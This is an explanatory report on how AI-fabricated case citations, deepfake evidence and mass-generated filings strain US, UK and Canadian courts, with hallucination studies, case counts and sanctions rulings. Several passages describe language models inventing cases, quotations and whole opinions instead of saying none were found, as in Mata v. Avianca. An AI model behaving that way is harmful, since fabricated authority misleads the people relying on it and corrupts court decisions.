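# AI-fabricated citations, synthetic evidence and mass-generated filings in the courts

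## What do courts depend on to reach correct decisions?

Courts settle disputes by deciding what happened and what the law requires, then ordering somebody to act on that decision. In the United States, England and other countries whose law descends from English law, judges seldom investigate cases themselves. The two sides present facts and legal arguments and challenge each other's, and a judge or jury decides based on what stands up to those challenges. Lawyers call this the adversarial system. How well it works depends on the quality of the material the parties submit and of the checking that follows.

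Generative AI, software that creates text, images or sound on request, has made three kinds of material much easier to produce. The first is the fabricated citation, a reference in a legal document to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. The second is synthetic evidence, an image, recording or document that someone has made or altered with AI and offers as proof of a fact. The third is the long, fluent court filing by a person without a lawyer.

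Writing on American procedure usually uses the federal courts as its example, though they hear only certain kinds of cases. Most cases go to state courts, as the reference entry *Civil Procedure* notes, and many states base their procedural rules on the federal ones. Tennessee's *Rule 11.02*, for instance, repeats the federal rule on what a person vouches for by presenting a paper to a court almost word for word.

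### One case from complaint to appeal

In an ordinary hypothetical dispute, hail damages a roof in Kansas, and the insurer refuses to pay the $90,000 claim because it thinks the roof had worn out. A federal court can hear the case because the homeowner and the insurer are from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000.

The homeowner starts by filing a complaint. It sets out the facts, the laws she believes the insurer broke, the harm and the outcome she wants, according to *Civil Litigation Process* (2021), a guide from the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group. The clerk's office accepts the complaint without checking whether any of it is true. The insurer's lawyers are the first to look for weaknesses in it. They may ask the judge to dismiss the case, in a brief that cites earlier decisions. The homeowner's lawyer then looks up those decisions, hoping to find one that a later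 court overruled or that involved different facts. The judge, usually with a law clerk's help, reads both briefs and the decisions that the ruling will depend on.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment. According to a procedural chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, the judge determines whether the parties still dispute any fact that matters. If they do not, the judge can decide the whole case without a trial. The parties may also settle at any point, and NWLC notes that very few cases go to trial. So in most cases no jury tests the documents, and a false one has its effect earlier, by changing how much the other side will pay to settle.

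If the roof case reaches trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may see, the lawyers cross-examine each other's witnesses, and the jury decides whom to believe. The homeowner must persuade the jury by a preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not", according to the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts.

The loser can appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they hear no witnesses and mostly defer to the jury on the facts. They also depend on what the lawyers did at trial. Under Rule 103 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a party can challenge a ruling that admitted evidence only if the ruling affected a substantial right and the party objected in time and stated the ground. A court may still notice a plain error to which nobody objected. Appeal judges can correct a trial judge's misreading of an insurance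 statute from the written record, but they will probably never know if the jury believed a forged recording. A party who discovers the forgery later can ask the trial court to reopen the judgment, usually within a year.

In *Palin v. New York Times*, an appeal corrected a trial judge's error about evidence. Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, sued the newspaper for libel over a 2017 editorial that linked her to the shooting of a congresswoman. The trial judge excluded articles that had debunked the link because he saw too little evidence that the responsible editor knew of them. According to a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the federal appeals court in New York held in 2024 that the judge was wrong to exclude the articles, because a reasonable juror could have found that the editor had read and remembered them. The correction came seven years after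 the editorial, and only because Palin had the means to keep litigating.

### Precedent, and why a citation passes on trust

Judges decide new cases partly by following old ones. When a higher court decides a point of law, its decision is a precedent that the courts beneath it must follow if the same point comes up again. The judge in the roof case must interpret Kansas insurance law as the Kansas Supreme Court has. Decisions from other states can persuade her but do not bind her. Much of a lawyer's skill lies in finding precedents that fit the case and showing that the opponent's precedents do not.

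A citation gives the location of a court opinion. "113 F.4th 245 (2d Cir. 2024)" refers to page 245 in volume 113 of the *Federal Reporter*, fourth series, where the Palin opinion begins. Anyone with a legal database can look it up. But a brief may cite dozens of cases, and a judge with hundreds of briefs to read will open the cases that seem decisive and assume the rest exist.

This habit was sensible while lying about a case was risky and laborious. Opponents had every reason to check and could expose the lie in minutes, and a lawyer could lose a career over it. Inventing a believable decision, with parties, a court, a date and plausible reasoning, was also harder than finding a real one. Judges therefore learned to worry about lawyers who stretched a precedent too far, but had little reason to suspect that the precedent did not exist.

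Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure backs this habit with a legal duty. It requires a lawyer to sign every paper submitted to the court, and a party without a lawyer must sign in person. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it serves no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis. The Supreme Court has held that a signing lawyer cannot pass this duty to a colleague, because the signature means that the signer has personally applied their judgment. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps pressing an argument after learning that it has lost its merit can violate the rule.

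A judge who finds a violation may, but need not, impose a sanction, which is a penalty such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's legal fees. The sanction must go no further than deterrence requires. When the opponent asks for sanctions, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Richmond reports that federal courts disagree about which standard applies when the judge acts unprompted, because the signer then has no such period. Some courts still ask only whether the signer behaved reasonably, while others, including the federal appeals court in New York, require proof of bad faith.

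That disagreement matters because the same false sentence can come from an honest mistake, carelessness or fraud. A lawyer who checked with reasonable care and still got it wrong made an honest mistake, which Rule 11 does not punish. A careless lawyer believes the sentence but never checked it, and a fraudulent one knows it is false. A language model has no intent when it hallucinates (produces fluent but false output), so a court has to look at who signed the filing and what that person did before signing. An objective test of reasonableness covers both careless and fraudulent signers, while a bad-faith test can let the careless ones go. Even under the objective test, carelessness does not always lead to a penalty. In a 1996 decision that Richmond cites, a federal appeals court refused to let a judge sanction lawyers who had filed a complaint without a proper inquiry, because scientific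 evidence unknown to them at the time turned out to support it.

### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also binds self-represented (or pro se) litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer. In *Business Guides* (1991), which involved a company that had a lawyer but signed a paper itself, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the rule mentions lawyers and parties "in a single breath" and held parties who sign to the same objective test of reasonableness. But what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a judge can expect less legal research from a roofer than from a law firm. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the Court had already told judges to hold complaints by people without lawyers to less stringent standards than complaints drafted by lawyers. Judges therefore try to find the real grievance in a muddled complaint and often give the person a chance to fix it.

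This leniency helps with the form of filings more than with checking citations. If the homeowner has no lawyer, the insurer's lawyers will still look up every case she cites, at their client's expense, but she has nobody to check the insurer's citations for her. Unless she has access to a legal database and knows how to read a decision, only the judge and the law clerk can catch a bad citation in the insurer's brief. When neither side has a lawyer, as often happens in state courts, the parties do little to check each other's citations.

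### What the judge screens and what the jury weighs

Two standards of proof govern what evidence a jury sees. The difference between them explains much of the trouble with deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings and images that convey something false.

For most questions about whether evidence is admissible, the judge must find the necessary facts by a preponderance of the evidence, the same "more likely than not" standard that the jury later applies to the whole case. The Supreme Court settled this in *Bourjaily* (1987), although the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard from its reporter that the text of the general rule still does not mention the standard. A smaller group of questions has a lower standard, which requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding". Under *Huddleston* (1988), the judge then asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact true,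 without weighing credibility or deciding whether the fact is true.

Authentication, the showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is, falls under the lower standard. Suppose the homeowner has a recording in which the insurer's adjuster admits that hail wrecked the roof. Rule 901 in the House Judiciary Committee print allows a witness to identify a voice if the witness has heard the speaker at any time, in person or over the telephone. The homeowner has spoken to the adjuster twice and testifies that the voice is his. That is normally enough to admit the recording, unless another rule excludes it. The insurer may still tell the jury that the recording is fake, but it can no longer keep the jury from hearing it.

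A judge makes a legal mistake by rejecting a document as fake when a reasonable juror could find it genuine. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), the trial judge believed government witnesses who attacked a defendant's Idaho birth certificate, and ruled that no reasonable person could find the certificate genuine. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this was an error. The certificate was an official document from the state's records office, which was enough for a juror to find it genuine, and the jury should have weighed it against the witnesses' testimony.

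Expert evidence has to meet a higher standard. Under Rule 702, which sets out what lawyers call the *Daubert* test after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule-makers added "more likely than not" to the text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to juries. So if the insurer's engineer claims to date hail damage by the colour of the shingles, and the judge thinks the method is probably unreliable, the judge must exclude the testimony. But the same judge would let the jury hear the homeowner's recording, even if it seemed probably fake, as long as a reasonable juror could find it genuine.

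Courts sometimes confuse the authenticity of evidence with its reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an online essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a Louisiana case about Google Earth screenshots of a plaintiff's roof. Such a screenshot is authentic if it came from Google Earth, and reliable if Google Earth shows the roof accurately. But the court relied on an earlier appeals decision that made reliability part of authentication. The distinction matters for AI because deepfakes raise problems of authenticity, while machine-generated evidence, such as a program's openly presented analysis of roof photographs, raises problems of reliability. Separate proposals for new evidence rules address each.

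The essay also shows how much authentication relies on testimony. Of nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication by proof of an accurate process or system, thirteen also mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge. This is a small and specialised set, and most authentication never produces a written opinion. But the pattern fits how the rule works, since a witness swears that the item is genuine and cross-examination is supposed to expose a lie. Cross-examination is much less effective when the witness sincerely believes a fake is genuine.

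### Courts as a correction mechanism

A correction mechanism is an institution that can find an error or a wrong, establish what happened and order a remedy that others obey. Courts are correction mechanisms, as are regulators, auditors and the press, but few of the others can force a company to open its files and then to pay.

To do this work, a court has to meet four requirements. Its findings must be accurate often enough that the remedy goes to the right person. They must also be timely, since a judgment for the homeowner does little good once the rain has ruined the house. Access must be affordable, because if proving a $90,000 claim costs $100,000, the insurer can safely refuse to pay. And the parties and the public must accept the result, even when they dislike it, because a court has only a few marshals and cannot enforce every judgment against people who think the process is a sham.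 Rule 102 of the evidence rules covers the first three requirements by referring to truth and to unjustifiable expense and delay. It does not mention acceptance, perhaps because no rule of evidence could secure it.

These requirements pull against each other. More checking makes decisions more accurate, and it also makes them slower and dearer.

The same requirements apply when an AI system causes the harm. Suppose the insurer turned down the roof claim because a program misread an aerial photograph. The homeowner can sue under her contract, without a new AI statute or a regulator's permission. In discovery, her lawyer can demand the photograph, the program's output and the messages of the employees who relied on it. Other people might sue over a dangerous product or discrimination in hiring. The law on some of these claims is unsettled, and a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Still,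 a court may be the only place where an individual can force an unwilling company to explain itself. If courts become slower or easier to mislead, people harmed by AI systems will lose some of that power, as will everyone else.

### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Fabricated citations, synthetic evidence and mass-generated filings are problems with a shared cause. Such material now takes far less time and money to produce, but the time and money needed to check it have not fallen nearly as much.

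In an example with hypothetical numbers, a chatbot writes a brief with 25 citations in two minutes. The opposing lawyer needs ten minutes per citation to find the case, read the relevant part and see whether it supports the point. Checking all 25 takes a little over four hours and costs about $1,700 at $400 an hour. If the brief is worthless, its author has lost two minutes. A judge may later order the author to pay the bill, but by then the opponent has done the work, and an author without money cannot pay.

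The time and money needed to produce filings and evidence used to screen out some of what would otherwise have reached the courts. A person who had to spend a week on a brief, or hire a studio to forge a recording, needed a strong reason to do it. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and it kept out poor people with good claims as well as baseless claims from rich people. Cheaper drafting helps those poor people, but it also means a judge can infer much less from the effort behind a filing about whether it deserves her time.

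The gap between the effort of producing material for a court and the effort of checking it varies with the material. Software can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, so for wholly invented cases the effort of checking could fall nearly as far as the effort of producing them, if lawyers and courts use the tools. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument still takes a reader who understands both. A disputed recording may need a forensic expert, whose fee can exceed the sum at stake. A judge still has to read and rule on a long filing even if it contains no false statements.

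## How do invented cases get into court filings, and how often?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It has learned the pattern of a citation, including the party names, page and year, from legal text in its training data. When thousands of documents cite a case, the most likely continuation is usually correct. But the model has rarely or never seen the details of an obscure case, so the most likely continuation is whatever fits the pattern. If the homeowner in the roof case asks a chatbot for a Kansas decision that made an insurer pay for hail damage to an old roof, the model may write a plausible surname and the name of a real insurer, then add plausible numbers. Unless the chatbot also runs a search, nothing in this process checks that the case exists.

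Sometimes the numbers lead to a real page. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Volume 995 does have a case at page 348, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

When language models find no suitable case, they often invent one instead of reporting that they found none. Kalai and colleagues think this happens because training and testing reward correct answers, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure (summarised in Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

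Demir measured this tendency with a multiple-choice exercise built from US court opinions. Each item shows a passage that cites a case, and the model must pick the holding (the cited court's ruling on the point) that belongs there. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these", an option in every item. Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The percentages don't carry over to court filings, because these were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings and choosing from a list is not the same as drafting a brief. The most careful system, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items with no correct holding, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did have one.

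Newer models don't always invent fewer citations than older ones. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early models invented about 25% of them. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent of each other, which is only roughly true, a brief with 25 citations would have a 27% chance of containing at least one invented case at the lower rate and an 82% chance at the higher one. The later models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which a reader is less likely to recognise. The newest model tested was GPT-5.1, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

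### What a legal database fixes

Companies that sell legal research tools try to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, which connects the model to a database of real decisions. The software searches for decisions related to the question and puts the passages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This helps because the model can copy a real name and number instead of producing them from memory. But the search may return the wrong decisions, or no decision on the point may exist, which is the situation Demir simulated. The model also still writes the answer itself, so it can misstate a decision that the search correctly found.

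The best-known measurement is now mostly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading legal research tools, some of which had been advertised as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Both Demir and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cite this result. The figure includes answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support, so it is not the share of invented cases, though it is easy to misread that way. Demir compares it with a separate finding that general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

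*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a more recent test in which Harvey, a legal AI company, examined whole briefs written by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Neither Harvey's test nor Demir's gives an updated error rate for the products that Magesh and colleagues examined.

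Court decisions at least show that the problem has outlasted the first generation of tools. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions about such errors from around the world. In three cases from a two-day span in April 2026, it lists the tool as LexisNexis in a New York case with seven invented decisions, LexisNexis's Protégé assistant in a California case with three, and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel in another with one. These attributions may be wrong, because the court often has only the lawyer's word for which tool it was, and a lawyer in trouble has a reason to name a respectable one.

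### Invented, misquoted and misdescribed cases

An invented case is the simplest of the errors in these filings. In a Nevada lawsuit that Liu and colleagues cite, a self-represented plaintiff relied on "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. A false quotation attributes words to a real decision that does not contain them. In a Colorado case against a video-game company, the plaintiff quoted a sentence about the power of courts to punish bad faith from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision in which the sentence does not appear. A misdescribed case is real but doesn't support the point it is cited for. A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must show, but the decision contains no such rule.

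A citation lookup usually exposes an invented case. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a free one. Catching a false quotation means searching the text of the opinion, and catching a misdescribed case means reading it carefully. Even an accurately described case may not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent, a trial court's ruling and a binding statute do not justify the same kind of claim, and that jurisdiction and date also matter.

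AI can do some of this checking, though not yet reliably. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84% of them. But its combined accuracy score was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

Invented cases make up about half of the recorded errors. LawDistrict, a company, classified 3,609 errors as 53% fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Demir counts court matters instead and finds a real authority cited for something it doesn't support in 933 of 2,203 (42%). The two results are compatible because one brief can contain several kinds of error. Both probably understate misdescription, because a judge can be certain that a case doesn't exist but may attribute a bad description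 to ordinary advocacy, since lawyers have always stretched precedents.

### How the error survives until filing

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, shows how a drafter can miss invented cases. The lawyers for an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT because their research subscription had limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. They had asked ChatGPT for theopinions, and it had invented those too.

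A drafter may cite an invented case without having set out to use AI. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which said the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Lawyers often sign filings trusting that someone else, such as a junior colleague or a second firm, has checked the cases. When judges ask them to explain invented cases, they often say they were short of time. Self-represented litigants generally have no one to check their filings, and Liu and colleagues note that many don't know AI can make up a case.

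After a brief is filed, opposing lawyers are the next safeguard against invented cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* collects cases in which that safeguard failed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had demanded an explanation for them. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), roughly half the cases in an immigrant's brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as decisions of the appeals court hearing the case, and the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), the appeal brief for a woman who had tripped on a loose brick cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented the law in ten others. Two sets of opposing lawyers received the brief and neither raised the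 problem, which the judges found while preparing for the hearing. The city's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

For a few days in 2023, a search on a commercial database could have misled even a careful lawyer. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, imported the fake opinion's full text along with the ruling and added links to the citations inside it. According to UNC Law Library, both soon replaced the text with an image that nobody can search or link to.

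### The counts

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. His database held 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 on 16 December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The database itself listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and reports 2,184 cases as of the 10th. Demir's figure of 2,203, in a paper from the same month, seems to come from the same list. The database grew by just under three cases a day between June and December 2025 and by about five a day between May and October 2026.

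The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases, or 68%, and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, compiled a separate list by searching published Canadian decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a cited case. The search found 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals, issued between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, that flagged at least 211 invented cases. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. The total number of invented cases is a minimum because 54 of the decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them. In 29 decisions, the court did not establish that AI was the source.

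*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October. Lee, a barrister, had known of only two or three such cases in February 2025. His list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so it is not directly comparable with the Canadian one. Employment tribunals account for 24 entries, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes with public bodies over matters such as tax and immigration, accounts for another 21.

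| Collection | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2026 (Vaquill's count of Charlotin's list) | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 (Lee) | 100 | 64 (64%) | 18 (18%) |
| Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 (Macintosh Zheng) | 111 | 87 (78%) | not given |

In all three countries, most entries involve people without lawyers. In the US, their share has hardly changed as the total has grown. In October 2025, Cronkite News (2025) found that 189 of the 324 US cases in the database (58%) involved self-represented litigants. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October. A few remaining entries involve expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges.

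In October 2025, the database held 114 US cases involving lawyers. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than a thousand. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

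Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small-firm lawyer using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That seems right as a description of who gets caught, although the part about ChatGPT rests on less than a third of the sample. It does not establish that small firms are more careless, which would require knowing what share of all court filings they produce and how often cite-checkers at large firms catch invented cases before anyone outside the firm sees them. If small firms mostly represent plaintiffs, that may partly explain the plaintiffs' share.

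### What the counts leave out

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions, which he calls judgment calls, for cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore includes a filing only if somebody spotted the error, a judge wrote about it, and the decision reached Charlotin. It misses cases where the judge ignores a bad citation and rules on other grounds.

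Two independent counts suggest that the list is reasonably sound within those limits. Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on opinions that discuss suspected hallucinations, and on 5 June 2026 UNC Law Library found 797 such opinions on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis. Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases at the start of that month. Most of the difference is in state courts, where he had about 340 cases, compared with 216 on Lexis and 152 on Westlaw. Liu and colleagues report more than 1,000 filings, but their total isn't independent confirmation because they merged Charlotin's data with their own.

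Volunteers supply part of the collection. Charlotin invites readers to send in cases, and many entries credit an outside contributor, with the same few names recurring under the American ones. A country whose courts publish little, or where nobody has taken an interest, will appear to have fewer cases than it does. Several of those counting cases also have a commercial interest. Charlotin and Macintosh Zheng have both built citation checkers, and Vaquill sells legal data. This is no reason to doubt the individual decisions, which anyone can look up, but it is relevant when one of these sources calls the problem systemic.

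The rise could also reflect greater vigilance, since judges who have read about *Mata* look harder for invented cases. But its size suggests that much of it is real. American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and *Mata* had been famous since the middle of 2023, so it's hard to believe that judges' attention increased nearly as much in that one year. eDiscovery Today also doubts that better detection explains the rise, and asks why, if it does, nobody has found many older cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a weaker argument because the database depends on what judges wrote at the time, and hardly anyone goes back to check the citations in a three-year-old brief, so it would show few cases from those years either way.

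The larger gap is that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, or how many of them contain an invented case that no one challenged. The counts therefore can't show whether AI-assisted briefs are more or less likely to contain an invented case than they were two years ago, or whether self-represented litigants make the mistake more often than lawyers do.

Better estimates of how often references are invented exist for scientific papers than for court filings. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site for preprints in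 physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. The invented references were thinly spread, typically a few in an otherwise normal paper. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators.

Researchers could do the same for courts by drawing a random sample of briefs, looking up every citation and comparing the results with those for briefs from 2021. The baseline would matter there too, since Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009. Free Law Project already has software that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection. Getting the briefs would be harder, because although federal filings are in one electronic system, most American cases are in state courts, whose records are scattered.

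Courts may well catch a larger share of invented references than arXiv does, because arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, whereas opposing lawyers can help their clients by finding a fake. But in *Landberg*, two sets of opposing lawyers had that incentive and still let at least thirteen bad citations through.

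## How do courts punish fabricated citations, and does it deter them?

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them in *Mata v. Avianca*. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He mainly faulted them for continuing to defend the invented cases when challenged. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

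Fines of that size became common. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama listed five cases from the preceding months in which lawyers had promptly admitted the error and paid between $500 and $3,000. In a sixth, the plaintiff's law firms had to pay $31,100 towards the other side's fees and costs.

In June 2025, the English High Court considered two cases of fabricated citations together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man suing a London council. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, a solicitor had filed papers citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools and he had not checked it. The court said that guidance to lawyers alone was not enough. It listed its powers, which range from public criticism to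 referral to the police, and referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, but it did not start proceedings, partly because she was junior.

### From fines to a lost case

Seven weeks after *Ayinde*, Judge Manasco also decided that fines were not enough. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a suit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases on two routine points about discovery and added five bad citations to two motions. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, signed them without looking up the additions. William Lunsford, who led the group, let his name appear on both. The firm had warned all its lawyers about this risk in June 2023, and Reeves admitted that he had broken its policy.

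Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to the client, opponent and judge in each of their pending cases, and to every lawyer at the firm. She did not fine them. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She added that a fine did not reflect how serious the misconduct was and had little effect on a lawyer whose client kept him on, as the Alabama agency had.

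Judge Katherine Polk Failla went further in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026) and made the lawyer's client lose the case. Steven Feldman represented Affable, one of many companies that a toy maker had sued in New York over its trademarks. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected version, and later falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull then told the court himself.

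When Failla ordered Feldman to explain, he sent her a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria. In it he argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and supported this with a quotation he attributed to *Mata* that actually came from a law firm's article about the case. While he waited for his hearing, he filed a third document that cited another invented case. At the hearing he testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, and admitted that he had never checked it himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he had not had time.

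Failla struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on whether it had infringed anything. Feldman had been too busy to check the brief. In October, Failla ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for the work MacMull's side had done on the false citations, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59. Failla accepted MacMull's rate of $575 an hour but cut the fees by 10%, mostly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. Those figures imply about 73 hours of work.

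The penalties in *LiveVideo*, another New York case, rose because the first ones had no effect. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* traces the case through three rulings. In September 2025 the court imposed a $10,000 penalty on the plaintiff and its lawyer jointly, referred the lawyer for discipline and restricted the plaintiff's further filings. It did so mainly because the suit had an improper purpose and the lawyer had let other people file papers under his login. One brief still contained a chatbot's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff then defied the order by filing many new motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, such as invented cases and leftover prompts. Even its brief opposing sanctions cited invented cases. In June 2026 Judge Ho awarded the defendants $85,056. The award was for more than fake citations, because the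 motions also broke a court order and repeated arguments the court had already rejected.

Appeals courts have become stricter too. Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* describes a ruling against two lawyers as the highest sanctions the firm had seen for invented citations. When the Sixth Circuit asked the lawyers to explain themselves, they disputed the clerk's authority to ask. The court reasoned that a fake case may be a sign of a worthless argument, since a chatbot asked to support a claim that has no support must make something up. This is sometimes true, but in *Johnson* the corrected motions showed that real cases supported the same points. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the lawyer had to pay $5,000 for the hallucinations and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal.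 The client, who had filed several motions himself, also had to pay $2,500. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and that court too referred the lawyer to the bar in addition to imposing a fine.

Courts still impose small fines. In February 2026 a Kansas federal judge fined one lawyer $5,000 and two others $3,000 each over a brief containing ChatGPT fabrications, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), although she also revoked the first lawyer's admission to her court. Another Alabama federal judge, Terry Moorer, repeated Manasco's phrase about conduct worse than "mere recklessness" but, according to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*, set the fine at $5,000, the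 same as in *Mata*. Cases that reach the news cannot establish the average penalty, but they suggest that penalties have risen much less for lawyers who apologise after a first offence than for those who persist.

### When carelessness counts as bad faith

An invented citation nearly always breaks Rule 11. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the cases they rely on and so confirm that they exist. But breaking the rule is not always enough for a penalty.

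When a judge considers sanctions on her own initiative, the lawyer does not get 21 days to withdraw the filing. The federal appeals court that covers New York therefore requires a finding of bad faith in such cases, because lawyers might otherwise avoid bold but honest arguments for fear of being penalized without a chance to withdraw them. The appeals court that covers Alabama instead requires conduct "akin to contempt", which Manasco does not read as requiring bad faith. Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Is Sanctioned for Suspected AI Fabricated Citations* reports that a federal judge in California also found a lawyer's conduct "akin to contempt", and penalized her $1,500 for citing more than a dozen fictitious cases and then not being frank about them.

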